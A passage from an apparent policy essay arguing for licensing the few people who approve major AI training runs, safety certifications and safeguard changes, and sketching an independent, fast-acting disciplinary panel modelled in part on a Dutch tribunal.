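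Finally, companies could move the work abroad, which is a serious problem if the licence covers research but less so if it covers releasing a model to customers. An engineer who designs a building from abroad must still meet the rules where the building stands. Similarly, a company that trained its model abroad would need a licensed person's approval before selling it in a large market. The rule wouldn't cover a model that the company used only internally or released free for anyone to download.

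The objections about entry barriers and free speech seem decisive against licensing AI research in general, but they are much weaker against licensing a few hundred people who approve the most dangerous steps.

### Which tasks to reserve, and who would judge

| Reserved task | What would count as a breach |
|---|---|
| Approving the start of a training run above a set size | Approving it without the safeguards that the law or the company's own framework requires |
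| Certifying the safety tests before release | Certifying tests that nobody ran, or leaving out bad results |
| Approving a change that weakens safeguards on a model in use | Approving it without assessing the risk, or hiding the change |

Anyone could still write papers, study models, train small ones and criticise large ones without a licence. The breaches concern what the licence holder did and knew, so a panel wouldn't have to decide whether the model was safe. An honest mistake about a new danger shouldn't end anyone's career.

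The panel shouldn't rely on employers to refer cases, as the Dutch tribunal did. It would need an investigator who could demand documents without waiting for a complaint, and funding from a levy set by law so that companies couldn't threaten its budget. A judge could chair it, with technical members who own no shares in AI companies and have agreed not to join one for several years. It might have to recruit some of these members from other countries to avoid asking people to judge their friends.

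The same panel could rule on refusals. If it found that a licence holder had reasonable grounds to refuse, the law could bar the employer from dismissing or demoting them for refusing.

The panel would also have to be much faster than the Dutch committee. In 2023 the committee's rulings came an average of 618 days after the report, and cases that went to appeal took about four years. An AI company might replace a model several times in 618 days. The panel would need the power to suspend a licence within days if the danger seemed serious, and hold the full hearing afterwards.
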